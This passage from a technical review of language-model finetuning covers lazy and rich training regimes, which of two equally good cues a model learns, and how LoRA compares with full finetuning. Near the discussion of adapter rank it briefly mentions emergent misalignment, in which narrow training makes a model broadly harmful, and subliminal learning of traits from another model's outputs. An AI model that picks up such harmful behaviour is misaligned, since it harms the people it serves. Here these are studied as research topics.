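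Suppose features A and B have pretrained strengths of 4 and 1, and the new data consist of one example with A = 1, B = 2 and a target of 2. Any solution must satisfy β_A + 2β_B = 2. The first three rows of the table give the solutions that minimise the simple penalties, and the last three give those found by solving the network's equations with a tiny c.

| Penalty or network | β_A | β_B | Output when only A is present |
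|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain ℓ2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| ℓ2 weighted by pretrained strength | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| λ = 0, γ = 0 | 0.985 | 0.507 | 0.985 |
| Same, with hidden weights cut to a tenth | 0.262 | 0.869 | 0.262 |
| λ = 0, γ = 10 | 0.409 | 0.795 | 0.409 |

The ℓ1 penalty makes only β_B nonzero, because a unit of β_B contributes twice as much to the output as a unit of β_A. The plain ℓ2 penalty makes the coefficients proportional to the inputs. The weighted penalty β_A²/4 + β_B²/1 penalizes A less because pretraining relied on it, so A gets the larger coefficient even though B contributes more per unit in this example. All three solutions fit the data perfectly but give different outputs for an input that contains only A.

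Suppose a third feature, C, always has the same value as B in the new data but played no part in pretraining. With the hidden weights cut to a tenth and c = 0.001, B's coefficient is about 500 times C's and more than three times A's. The network relies mainly on one feature, B, from among those used in pretraining, which makes this a small example of nested feature selection.

### Why the two preferences compete

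Anguita and colleagues use two measures that Lippl and Lindsey introduced. One is the ℓ-order, L, the percentage by which a feature's penalty rises when its coefficient grows by 1%. It is 1 for an ℓ1 penalty and 2 for an ℓ2 penalty, so a lower value means a stronger preference for sparse solutions. The other is the pretraining dependence, D, the percentage by which the penalty changes when the feature's pretrained strength grows by 1%. It runs from 0, when pretraining makes no difference, to −1, when doubling the strength halves the penalty. Together they define four regimes:

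| Regime | L | D | Penalty | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | 1 | 0 | Σ\|β\| | λ near −1, γ near 0 |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | 2 | −1 | Σβ²/\|β_PT\| | c near 0, λ near 1 |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | 2 | 0 | Σβ² | very large c or γ |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | below 2 | below 0 | between the others | small c and γ, moderately negative λ |

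The ideal would be L = 1 and D = −1, a full preference for sparsity together with full use of pretraining. The proof that no network can have both takes one line. Pretraining affects the penalty only through k, and differentiating the formula gives

D = −κ(L − 1)/2

where κ, which lies between 0 and 2, is the percentage by which k changes when the pretrained strength grows by 1%. If L is 1, D must be 0. For D to reach −1, L would have to be 2. The reason is that k only sets the size against which the penalty compares a coefficient. A penalty proportional to |β| treats all sizes alike, so it makes no difference what k is.

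The preference for sparsity also grows slowly as the hidden weights shrink. For a feature whose new coefficient equals its pretrained one, with a tiny c, λ = 0 and γ = 0, the formula gives L = 1.89 and D = −0.89, which is almost fully lazy. Halving the hidden weights gives L = 1.59 and D = −0.59, and cutting them to a tenth of their original size gives L = 1.23 and D = −0.23. This explains why Lippl and Lindsey had to rescale the weights to make finetuning select among pretrained features.

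Changing λ from 0 to −0.99 has the same effect as cutting the hidden weights to a tenth. Anguita and colleagues explain that a negative λ puts most of a feature's strength in the output weights, so resetting them leaves only a small hidden weight. This explanation makes sense when c is about as large as the pretrained coefficients, because training keeps w² − v² fixed at λc on each path. But in their baseline simulations c is 0.001 and the pretrained coefficients are about 3, so the two layers are almost equally strong after pretraining, whatever λ is.

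At such a small c, the effect of λ comes from the step that makes the two paths equal. Anguita and colleagues set both hidden weights to the sum of the two pretrained ones, w⁺ and w⁻, and

(w⁺ + w⁻)² = (w⁺)² + (w⁻)² + 2w⁺w⁻ ≈ |β_PT| + λ|β_PT|

At λ = 0, one path ends pretraining near zero, so the sum of the two paths is approximately equal to the other path. Near λ = −1, the two hidden weights have opposite signs and almost cancel, which erases features that pretraining had made strong. The formula is still correct for the network as defined, but this cancellation does not occur in a network without paired paths.

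### Which regime learns fastest

Anguita and colleagues predicted the error on new inputs using the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that gives the typical behaviour of very large systems but isn't fully rigorous. They checked the predictions by training networks with 5,000 input features on 50 to 2,500 examples. The pretraining task used a tenth of the features. The simulations agreed with the theory.

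The best regime depended on which features the new task used. The lazy, pretraining-dependent regime needed the fewest examples when the new task used exactly the same features as pretraining. The mixed regime did best when the task used a small subset of those features, and the networks closest to the rich, pretraining-independent regime did best when it used a small set of entirely different features. Large values of c or γ removed the advantage of both sparsity and shared features.

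The quality of pretraining also matters. When Anguita and colleagues pretrained on too few examples to find the correct coefficients, a negative λ could help even on tasks that used all the same features, because it left finetuning freer to correct those coefficients. After very weak pretraining, λ made little difference because there was hardly anything for finetuning to reuse.

### Tests in larger networks

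Anguita and colleagues looked for the same effects in ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 18 layers. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and finetuned it to tell the other two apart. They chose the classes at random and repeated the experiment 50 times according to the main text, though the appendix gives 30 random seeds for the plots.

To imitate a negative λ, they multiplied the initial weights of all but the last stage of the network by a factor below 1, which improved accuracy after finetuning. Enlarging all the initial weights, the counterpart of a larger c, reduced accuracy. Shrinking the final classification layer after pretraining, the counterpart of a smaller γ, improved accuracy at intermediate numbers of examples. The benefit of smaller initial weights in the earlier stages persisted when they finetuned on photographs of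 house numbers, used Adam, or pretrained on 60 classes and finetuned on 40.

They also compared the network's signals before and after finetuning. After finetuning, the signals in the last stage varied along fewer directions, nearly all of which had been present before. Nested feature selection would produce this pattern, but so might any training that keeps two classes apart and discards other details.

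These results agree with the theory's predictions about which changes help, but they don't confirm its mechanism. The ResNet has no paired paths that could cancel. It also uses batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, so shrinking a layer's weights mainly affects how quickly training changes their direction. Smaller weights in the early layers might also improve what pretraining learns. Accuracy didn't change steadily with the factor, although Anguita and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the neighbouring settings that were out of order.

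Lippl and Lindsey had earlier rescaled the weights of whole pretrained networks, using the same 98 classes for pretraining and two for finetuning. Shrinking a ResNet's weights before finetuning improved its accuracy. Shrinking or enlarging the weights of a Vision Transformer, which applies the architecture of language models to images, made it perform worse. Its signals showed the pattern of nested feature selection even without rescaling. So the best scale depends on the architecture and can't be predicted from the theory of small networks.

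In the other test, Anguita and colleagues trained a Transformer with one hidden layer on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. For example, 30 + 7 is 4 modulo 33. They pretrained it on addition and multiplication modulo 33, 145 and 194 for a million steps, then finetuned it on modular addition for 32,000 steps. (One figure caption describes the finetuning task as multiplication.) Three of the nine finetuning moduli were the pretraining ones. Another three, 55, 87 and 97, were new, but their prime factors had all occurred in the pretraining moduli. The last three, 49, 127 and 169, had only new prime factors.

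Shared factors allow reuse because the remainder modulo 55 follows from the remainders modulo 5 and 11. A network that tracks remainders modulo 11 to work modulo 33 can use the same feature to work modulo 55. Moduli with new prime factors were noticeably harder, and starting with smaller weights in the embedding (the first layer) generally lowered the error. These results support the idea that finetuning reuses features, but Anguita and colleagues didn't report which regime the Transformer was in.

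### What may not carry over to language models

The biggest difference from finetuning a language model is that, in the theory, the coefficients start again from zero after pretraining, which only lowers the penalty on using a feature. Finetuning a language model normally keeps the output layer and starts from a model that already gives sensible answers. If we skip the reset in the two-feature example, with λ = 0 and a tiny c, the network starts with coefficients of 4 and 1 and an output of 6 for the training example. Gradient descent then shrinks the coefficients to 1.66 and 0.17, which fit the example. When only A is present, the output is 1.66, well outside the range from 0 to 1 that the three simple penalties gave. Pretraining therefore has an even stronger influence here than in the lazy, pretraining-dependent regime.

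Without the reset, the signs of the coefficients also matter. A positive pretrained coefficient can easily shrink towards zero, but it can become negative only if the almost unused second path grows. Anguita and colleagues made the paths equal to remove this bias, which would have hidden the effects they wanted to study.

On six tasks, Malladi and colleagues either put the question as a prompt and kept the pretrained output layer, or replaced that layer with a new classifier. On some tasks, a linear fit on the pretrained gradients came within about three points of real finetuning with the prompt, but the gap was up to 16 points with the new classifier, even though they had trained the classifier on its own first. Keeping the output layer therefore seems to make finetuning lazier. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024), by Tomihari and Sato,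 also finds that training the output layer first changes how the rest of the network learns.

The theory also assumes a fixed list of separate features, squared error and training until no error remains. In a language model, features overlap and can change direction, the usual loss on text never reaches zero, and Adam scales its steps differently from plain gradient descent. The exact penalty is therefore unlikely to hold for language models. The general trade-off is more likely to carry over, because it depends on how the size of a needed change compares with the strength of the existing features.

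### When language-model finetuning stays lazy

A language model stays in the lazy regime if its output follows the first-order approximation and its gradient features barely change during training. Finetuning in this regime resembles the weighted ℓ2 penalty more than nested feature selection, because it reuses strong features without searching for a small set.

Finetuning can leave the lazy regime even when a linear fit could solve the task. When sorting news stories by topic, Malladi and colleagues found that a linear fit did nearly as well as finetuning with Adam, yet the Adam run left the lazy regime. They suggest that a very small learning rate would also have solved the task, but that the best-scoring run used a larger one. So the learning rate, which developers usually choose for accuracy, can determine whether finetuning is lazy.

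Rahimi Afzal and colleagues point out that finetuning doesn't always produce linear behaviour, and they studied how to enforce it by penalizing distance from the pretrained weights. They proved an upper limit on the gap between the finetuned model and its linear approximation. The limit grows roughly with the square of training time without the penalty, and in proportion to training time with it. The proof assumes squared error and that the network changes smoothly.

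The measured effect was smaller in RoBERTa-base. On the film-review task, a penalty strength of 10 kept the weights much closer to their pretrained values, but the KL divergence between the finetuned model's predictions and those of its linear approximation fell only from 0.54 to 0.43. At a strength of 50, it fell to 0.32. Staying close to the pretrained weights therefore makes finetuning more linear, but it remains far from perfectly linear.

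Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied larger models in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*. They tracked the tangent kernel, a table of the inner products between the gradient lists of different inputs, which determines how training on one input affects the model's output on another. In four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, the kernel's cosine similarity to the kernel before finetuning usually stayed above 0.99. Under full finetuning it never fell below 0.985 in their tests, and in one model it stayed above 0.99 for 50 passes through the data. The kernel could grow or shrink, but this mostly changes the speed of learning, not its direction. They conclude that finetuning mainly amplifies features the model already has.

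A kernel can change more than a cosine of 0.99 suggests. By Wang and colleagues' bound, a cosine this high still allows the kernel's effect on training to deviate by up to about 14% of the kernel's overall size. It can also hide changes in which inputs affect each other. For example, if every entry in two tables is randomly set to 9 or 11, the tables have a cosine of about 0.99, even though their patterns of high and low entries are unrelated. If the inputs are similar, as 100 texts from the same financial task probably are, a large shared component could produce this effect.

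The amount of data seems to have little effect on how well the linear fit tracks finetuning, at least for small sets. *Helpful or Harmful Data* (2024) finetuned with prompts on between 1 and about 1,000 examples and found that the accuracy of the linear fit rose almost in step with that of finetuning, with a correlation of 0.97. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also interprets recent evidence as showing that finetuning is nearly linear. It adds that fully trained networks can provably learn some tasks from fewer examples than linearised ones, because they can learn features suited to the task.

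*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, both the weights and the outputs change almost in a straight line over time. This sounds like lazy training but doesn't establish it, because a model can follow a straight path while its features change steadily. The researchers could skip part of the training by extrapolating the weights, but they matched ordinary reinforcement learning only by periodically correcting the extrapolation, which suggests that the path is straight only over limited stretches.

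## Which of two equally good cues a finetuned model learns

In the diagonal network, finetuning penalises features more if pretraining hardly used them, so when two features fit the data equally well, it favours the one pretraining used more. We have no such formula for language models, but we can finetune one on data where two cues always agree, then test which cue it follows when they disagree.

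Suppose we finetune a model to recognise grammatical sentences, using sentences that contain "ever". In these sentences, "ever" is grammatical only if a negation governs it. But a cruder rule, accepting any sentence that contains "no" or "not", often gives the same answer.

| Sentence | Negation governs "ever" | Contains a negation word | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| No student who was wrong ever resigned. | yes | yes | yes |
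| The student who was wrong ever resigned. | no | no | no |
| The student who was not wrong ever resigned. | no | yes | no |

If the training data contain only sentences like the first two, both rules fit the data perfectly. Grammar is the intended feature and the presence of a negation word is the misleading one. A sentence like the last one is a separating example because the two rules give it different labels.

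In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) used such pairs to investigate a puzzle about the models of the time. Researchers could read who did what to whom from the internal signals of BERT, an early language model, with over 90% accuracy. Yet after finetuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT treated "the judge followed the lawyer" as following from "the lawyer followed the judge", because the two share all their words. In 10% of the training pairs with this kind of overlap, the second sentence didn't follow from the first, but these counterexamples weren't enough to correct the model.

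### Measuring how easy a feature is to extract

A classifier may eventually detect two features equally well but need far more examples to learn one of them. Minimum description length (MDL) probing measures this difference in bits. A feature's MDL is the total number of bits a sender would use to transmit the labels, which mark whether each sentence has the feature, to a receiver who already has the sentences. The sender transmits the labels in blocks of increasing size, using one bit per label in the first block. Before each later block, both sides train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use it to compress the block, as with Vergara-Browne and colleagues' compressed training examples. A label that the classifier gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

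Lovering and colleagues define the relative extractability of the intended feature as the MDL of the misleading feature divided by that of the intended one. A ratio above 1 means that the intended feature is easier to extract. For example, suppose there are 100 labels and the first 10 take 10 bits to encode. If the classifier has by then learned an easy feature and gives each later label a probability of 0.98, the other 90 take 2.6 bits, for an MDL of 12.6 bits. If a harder feature leaves the classifier guessing until it has seen 50 labels, the MDL is 51.5 bits, even though the final accuracy is the same. If the misleading feature is the easy one, the relative extractability of the intended feature is 12.6/51.5, or about 0.24.

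The measurement involved training all the model's weights, so it shows how quickly the model learns a feature during finetuning when there is no competing one. The experiments then tested whether this speed predicts which feature the model uses when there are two.

### How many separating examples a model needs

Lovering and colleagues used simple grammars to generate 20 datasets, each pairing an intended feature with a misleading one. The intended features were agreement between subject and verb, and the correct use of words like "ever" and of missing objects, as in "I know what you recognized". The misleading features included particular words, sentence length and tense. Each training set began with 2,000 sentences, and the share of separating examples ranged from 0% to 50%. For each pair, the researchers recorded the smallest share at which the finetuned model classified new sentences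 almost perfectly.

The model needed fewer separating examples when the intended feature was more extractable relative to the misleading one. The table gives the rank correlations between the required share and three measures. GloVe is a set of pretrained word vectors, used here with a small network as a baseline.

| Model | Relative extractability | MDL of intended feature alone | MDL of misleading feature alone |
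|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.44 | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.14 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.48 | −0.27 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.08 | −0.45 |
| GloVe baseline | −0.58 | 0.36 | −0.49 |

For BERT and RoBERTa, how hard the misleading feature was to extract predicted the result almost as well on its own as the ratio did. This may be because the misleading features in these datasets varied more in difficulty than the intended ones. When the intended feature was clearly easier to extract, the models learned it without any examples that separated the two features.

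The choice of measure matters most for the GloVe baseline. In Lovering's later summary, which uses average test performance instead of the required share, the correlation with relative extractability is 0.79 for BERT but only 0.14 for GloVe. The GloVe baseline could learn only 11 of the 20 intended features even without a competing feature.

One experiment trained a small network from scratch on number sequences, with the presence of the number 2 as the misleading feature. At one extreme, the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training sequences were examples that separated the two features. At the other, the intended feature was that the first and last numbers were equal, and the network kept making errors even with a large share of such examples.

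### Why a decodable feature can go unused

One feature can limit how much a model learns to use another. In the two-weight model, the strengthened feature supplied 1.8 of the target output of 2. Once the output matched the target, no gradient remained to increase the weaker feature's weight.

Suppose we add separating examples in which only the strong feature is present and the target is 0. The model can now fit every example perfectly only if the weak feature contributes the full 2. Training moves towards this solution slowly, because the original examples already have almost no error and only the separating examples still push the weights that way. If the separating examples make up 1% of the data instead of 10%, the correction takes about nine times as many steps. A short finetuning run can therefore end with the model still using the strong feature, even though only the weak one fits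 all the data.

Lovering and colleagues conclude that if pretraining hasn't made a feature extractable enough, finetuning may never lead the model to use it. They acknowledge that their correlations don't prove that extractability causes a model to use a feature. To test this, they suggest first training the model on another task that makes the intended feature easier to extract, then repeating the finetuning to see whether the model needs fewer separating examples.

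### The same test with reinforcement learning

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test with GPT-2 and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. The model continued short excerpts from film reviews. A separate classifier rewarded positive text if the prompt contained the intended feature and negative text if it didn't. In one task, training prompts began with "A film review:" or "Movie review:". The intended feature was the word "film" instead of "movie", and the misleading one was the opening "A". At test time, the prompt "A movie review:" contained the misleading feature but not the intended one.

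When no training examples separated the two features, the reward on prompts that did separate them was higher the easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the misleading one. Cruz and colleagues describe the correlations as statistically significant, though the data come from only six sentiment tasks and four similar tasks on toxic text. The table gives the share of training examples that had to separate the features for the model to earn a high reward on prompts containing only the misleading feature.

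| Intended feature | Misleading feature | Relative extractability | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Opening dash | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Opening dash | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | none |

The top and bottom rows use the same two features with their roles swapped. GPT-2 needed no separating examples when the dash was the intended feature, but when the dash was the misleading feature, even 50% separating examples didn't really solve the problem. At 50%, the model wrote negative text regardless of the prompt, which earns a high reward on separating prompts but fails when the intended feature is present. The order of the middle two rows is uncertain because their extractability estimates overlap within the margin of error.

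Adding more separating examples didn't reliably teach the intended feature either. The extra examples clearly helped on prompts that contained only that feature in the rating task, but the results for the other tasks were mixed. The model may have learned what to do with each kind of training prompt without learning the general rule. Cruz and colleagues excluded runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature, so the results describe only runs in which the model had learned at least part of the task.

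Supervised finetuning may teach a model a misleading cue before reinforcement learning starts. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced unwanted answers from the finished Tülu 3 model to accidental patterns in its supervised finetuning data. Many of these patterns survived the later training stages, and reinforcement learning didn't easily remove them.

### Predicting generalisation in larger models

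In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested a related prediction on 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. They took facts the models had seen in pretraining, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced the answers with arbitrary words. If "crab" replaced Europe and "zebra" replaced Asia, the model learned that Paris goes with "crab" and Tokyo with "zebra", without being told that the words stood for continents.

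A model can fit these examples by memorising each pair or by connecting the new words to continents. Only the second solution gives "crab" for Munich if Munich wasn't in the training data. Every model learned its training pairs perfectly, so any differences between models on new places came from how they had learned the pairs.

Before finetuning the model, Mehri and Schütze measured how well a linear classifier could read the original answers from its internal signals. Unlike Lovering and colleagues' measurement, this one left the model's weights unchanged. Across 70 kinds of fact, the correlation between this linear readability and accuracy on new cases was between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in accuracy between kinds of fact that linear readability accounts for, about 76% to 85%.

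The model's accuracy on the original facts predicted its later generalisation less well than linear readability did. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74 with generalisation, which fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for linear readability. Linear readability still had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for accuracy, the numbers of answers and training examples, and how often the places or other subjects appeared in pretraining text. A model can therefore state a fact correctly and still fail to use it when learning something new.

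The mistakes followed the same pattern. When a finetuned model gave the wrong word for a new case, the original answer behind that word was among the linear classifier's top three guesses 21.5% of the time (errors with several possible explanations were split equally among them). Shuffling the wrong answers reduced this to 8.8%. For the pretrained model's top three answers, the figure was 11.5%, falling to 7.3% after shuffling. Most errors remain unexplained and the evidence is correlational, but it extends the link between initial features and generalisation to much larger models.

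*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to help predict, before training began, which features finetuning would change. Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal signals into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The raw signals predicted the changes poorly.

### Whether adapter rank changes the winner

These correlations describe the effect of the initial features under largely fixed training settings. Lovering and colleagues, for example, used the same learning rate for every pretrained model. To isolate the effect of the settings, researchers have to vary them while keeping the model and data the same.

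In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) varied the rank of LoRA adapters and added misleading tokens, such as dates, to training texts from one category. In one test, they put a single date into every film review in one category and trained a rank-64 adapter. When they added a date to all 25,000 test reviews, the model put 24,686 of them in that category, regardless of their content.

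The effect of rank depended on how strong the cue was. In a model with 22 million weights, a higher rank increased reliance on a single added token. But when the added tokens made up 10% of the text in half the reviews of one category, a higher rank seemed to reduce this reliance. Compared with clean reviews, the misleading tokens raised accuracy by 20.1 points at rank 1 but only 7.0 points at rank 64.

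Training time explains much of that difference. The figures come from 500-step runs. After 30,000 steps, the gain was 5.3 points at rank 1 and 4.3 at rank 64, so longer training reduced the difference between the ranks from 13.2 points to 0.9. The measure also has a ceiling, because a model that classifies 95% of clean reviews correctly can gain at most 5 points from the misleading tokens. Llama 3 8B gained less than 1 point at every rank, which could mean that it ignored the tokens or that it had little room to improve.

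Other evidence suggests that apparent effects of rank can come from poorly chosen settings. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs, such as lists of numbers. Earlier experiments had found this only at intermediate adapter ranks, but the LessWrong post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports that it occurs at every rank and in full finetuning when the other settings are right. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants and found that their best scores were within 1–2% of each other once each method had a suitable learning rate. Similar scores don't prove that the models learned the same cues, but comparing methods at a single learning rate can mislead. Some explanations of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broadly harmful behaviour, rely on low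 adapter rank and call for the same caution.

Full finetuning doesn't stop models from relying on misleading cues. *FiLoRA* (2026) found that removing such cues changed many predictions, whether models were fully finetuned, finetuned with LoRA or only prompted.

The training objective may matter more, but the evidence is unclear. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared supervised finetuning with two preference-training methods, DPO and KTO, on three Llama models. On one instruction-following task in which 90% of the training data contained a misleading cue, average accuracy was 32.9% for supervised finetuning, 37.1% for DPO and 39.9% for KTO. But KTO's accuracy varied more across the three models, from 33.0% to 45.0%, than the average accuracy varied across the three methods.

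### Whether the learning rate or optimiser changes it

The clearest evidence that training settings can change which cue a network learns comes from image classifiers. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images in which an easy but misleading cue usually agreed with the intended one. In one dataset, a digit's colour matched its shape in 97.5% of the training images. Networks trained with higher learning rates relied more on the intended cue. They attribute this partly to confident mistakes on images where the two cues disagree, which produce large losses and therefore large updates away from the misleading cue. It isn't clear whether the same happens when finetuning a language model, where a high learning rate can also damage existing abilities.

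Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trained the same kind of network with either ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Muon, a newer optimiser. Each training image contained a handwritten digit and one bright pixel whose position always identified the digit. On images where the two cues disagreed, the SGD network followed the digit more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often.

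SGD learns the strongest features first, while Muon rescales each update so that it learns strong and weak features at similar speeds. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the stronger feature, so SGD relied on it for longer than Muon did. When Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon recognised the digits better. Neither optimiser was always better at avoiding the misleading cue.

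The initial features determine which cue starts with an advantage, and the optimiser affects how much that advantage matters. These two effects are hard to separate completely. Lovering and colleagues measured extractability by finetuning the model, so their measure depends on the optimiser and learning rate. Pretraining settings also affect the initial features. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports that features learned with Muon withstand corrupted inputs better than those learned with Adam or SGD, and transfer better to new tasks. The pretraining optimiser could therefore affect which cue a model learns in finetuning, even if the finetuning settings are the same.

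## Low-rank and full finetuning as the training data grow

A low-rank adapter can store only a limited amount of information from its training data, so it should fall further behind full finetuning as the data grow. Experiments since 2024 confirm this for datasets of billions of tokens. On the smaller datasets that most developers use, a well-tuned adapter performs almost as well as full finetuning, although the two methods can affect the model's other abilities differently.

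### The gap found in 2024

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared low-rank and full finetuning of Llama-2-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights, in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. In some runs they trained it on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, either Python code or mathematical web pages. In others they made up to 16 passes over questions with answers, 73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for mathematics. They used adapters of ranks 16, 64 and 256, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

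They measured learning with GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They measured forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before finetuning, by averaging the model's scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. The scores in the table are percentages and do not all come from the same point in training.

| Training data | Target test, full | Target test, rank 256 | Other tests, full | Other tests, LoRA |
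|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Raw mathematics | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Programming questions | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Mathematics questions | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

Trained on raw code, the rank-256 adapter needed all 20 billion tokens to score about what full finetuning scored after 4 billion. Trained on questions and answers, it caught up with full finetuning, but lower-rank adapters often didn't. After four passes through the programming questions, the rank-16 adapter scored 35.8% and the rank-64 adapter scored 41.7%.

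The adapters kept more of the model's other abilities than full finetuning did, by a wide margin after training on code but only slightly after training on mathematics. Models that learn less usually forget less, but this can't fully explain the difference, because the rank-256 adapter learned as much as full finetuning on the programming questions and still forgot less. On the mathematics questions, full finetuning gave a slightly better balance between learning and forgetting. Weight decay, a common way to restrain training, didn't reduce forgetting in the programming runs, perhaps because it pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values.

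Biderman and colleagues suspected that the rank limit caused the gap in learning. After only 250 million tokens of code, capturing 90% of the update from full finetuning took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, and the required rank kept rising as training continued. They acknowledged that a good low-rank solution might exist even though full finetuning doesn't find it.

### When an adapter runs out of room

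*LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines, gave a more favourable account of low-rank finetuning. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch on two datasets of instruction and reasoning examples, using ranks from 1 to 512 and tuning the learning rate for each setting. High-rank adapters and full finetuning had almost the same loss curve. Low-rank adapters followed that curve at first, but then their loss fell more slowly, without levelling off at a fixed floor. The slowdown came earlier at lower ranks.

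A rough calculation predicts where that point should be. Earlier research found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, close to what Tan and colleagues measured in adapters. A token of typical training text carries about 1 bit of information that the model couldn't predict. By this estimate, an adapter can store the unpredicted information from about two tokens per trained parameter.

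In Llama-2-7B, each unit of rank adds about 2.5 million trained parameters if every layer has an adapter. Rank 256 therefore gives 640 million parameters, which have the capacity for about 1.3 billion tokens. The 20 billion tokens of raw code are about 16 times that capacity, which fits the widening gap that Biderman and colleagues found. The 73 million tokens of programming questions use 6% of it.

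The estimate works less well for rank 64. That adapter should have room for about 320 million tokens, more than four times the programming set, yet it scored 8 points below full finetuning. Some of the difference may be chance, since HumanEval has only 164 problems. The 2-bit figure also describes what a network can hold after very long training, so an adapter's learning may slow well before it is full.

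Thinking Machines found that where an adapter is placed matters as well as its size. A transformer layer has attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens, and larger feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. A rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward matrices did better than a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices, although both had about 250 million parameters. Adapting both sets of matrices did no better than adapting the feed-forward matrices alone.

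The first-order approximation suggests a reason. The layers with the most weights contribute the most terms to the inner products between examples' gradients, so an adapter that leaves those layers out changes which examples affect each other. It therefore learns differently from full finetuning even when it has ample capacity.

LoRA's performance also fell more than full finetuning's when each step used a larger batch of examples, and raising the rank didn't help. Thinking Machines attribute this to training a product of two matrices instead of the weight matrix itself. One of the two starts at zero, so at first changing the other has almost no effect on the output.

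### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

The main reason is the amount of data. Thinking Machines agrees that LoRA falls behind on datasets as large as those used in pretraining. Biderman and colleagues had already matched full finetuning using LoRA with rank 256 on question-and-answer data, and with lower ranks too on Tülu-v2-mix, a general collection of instructions and conversations.

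The studies also measured different things. Thinking Machines compared losses in their supervised runs, while Biderman and colleagues counted solved problems. Models with similar losses can behave differently, as happened with LoRA in the experiments on multi-step procedures.

A larger comparison supports the favourable account of LoRA for small datasets. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights on four customer tasks from the company Baseten, using 5,000 examples of each. Full finetuning reached the same or a lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but rank-64 adapters achieved a median of 98% of full finetuning's improvement. Raising the rank above about 64 helped little, so the remaining 2% gap probably comes from how LoRA trains rather than from limited capacity.

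The best learning rate for LoRA was about 10 times that for full finetuning in Thinking Machines' experiments and about 33 times in those of O'Neill and colleagues. O'Neill and colleagues tried learning rates spaced about a factor of three apart, so the two ratios differ by only one step on their grid. Using the same learning rate for both methods would put one of them at a large disadvantage. Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 earlier studies of LoRA and its variants and found that 46 had reported results at a fixed learning rate.

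The studies still disagree about how much to scale the adapter's output. LoRA multiplies it by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a number the developer chooses. At rank 256, Biderman and colleagues got much better results with α = 512 than with α = 32 at every learning rate they tried. Thinking Machines used α = 32 throughout and couldn't improve on it, and O'Neill and colleagues also found 32 best in every test.

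### Intruder dimensions

Two models with the same score on the finetuning task can still have very different weights. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared such models using the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pieces and is also used in TinyLoRA. They compared the directions of the ten strongest pieces of each finetuned matrix with all the directions in the pretrained matrix. They called a piece an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to every pretrained direction was below a chosen threshold.

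The pretrained directions together span the whole space, so any intruder is a combination of them. But it can combine so many that it has little similarity to any one. A direction spread evenly over 4,096 pretrained directions has a similarity of only 1/√4096, or about 0.016, with each.

Adapters for LLaMA2-7B produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to 256, while full finetuning produced almost none. At rank 2,048, an adapter trained on mathematics looked like a fully finetuned model. Some of these models came from the experiments in which Biderman and colleagues had found less forgetting with LoRA.

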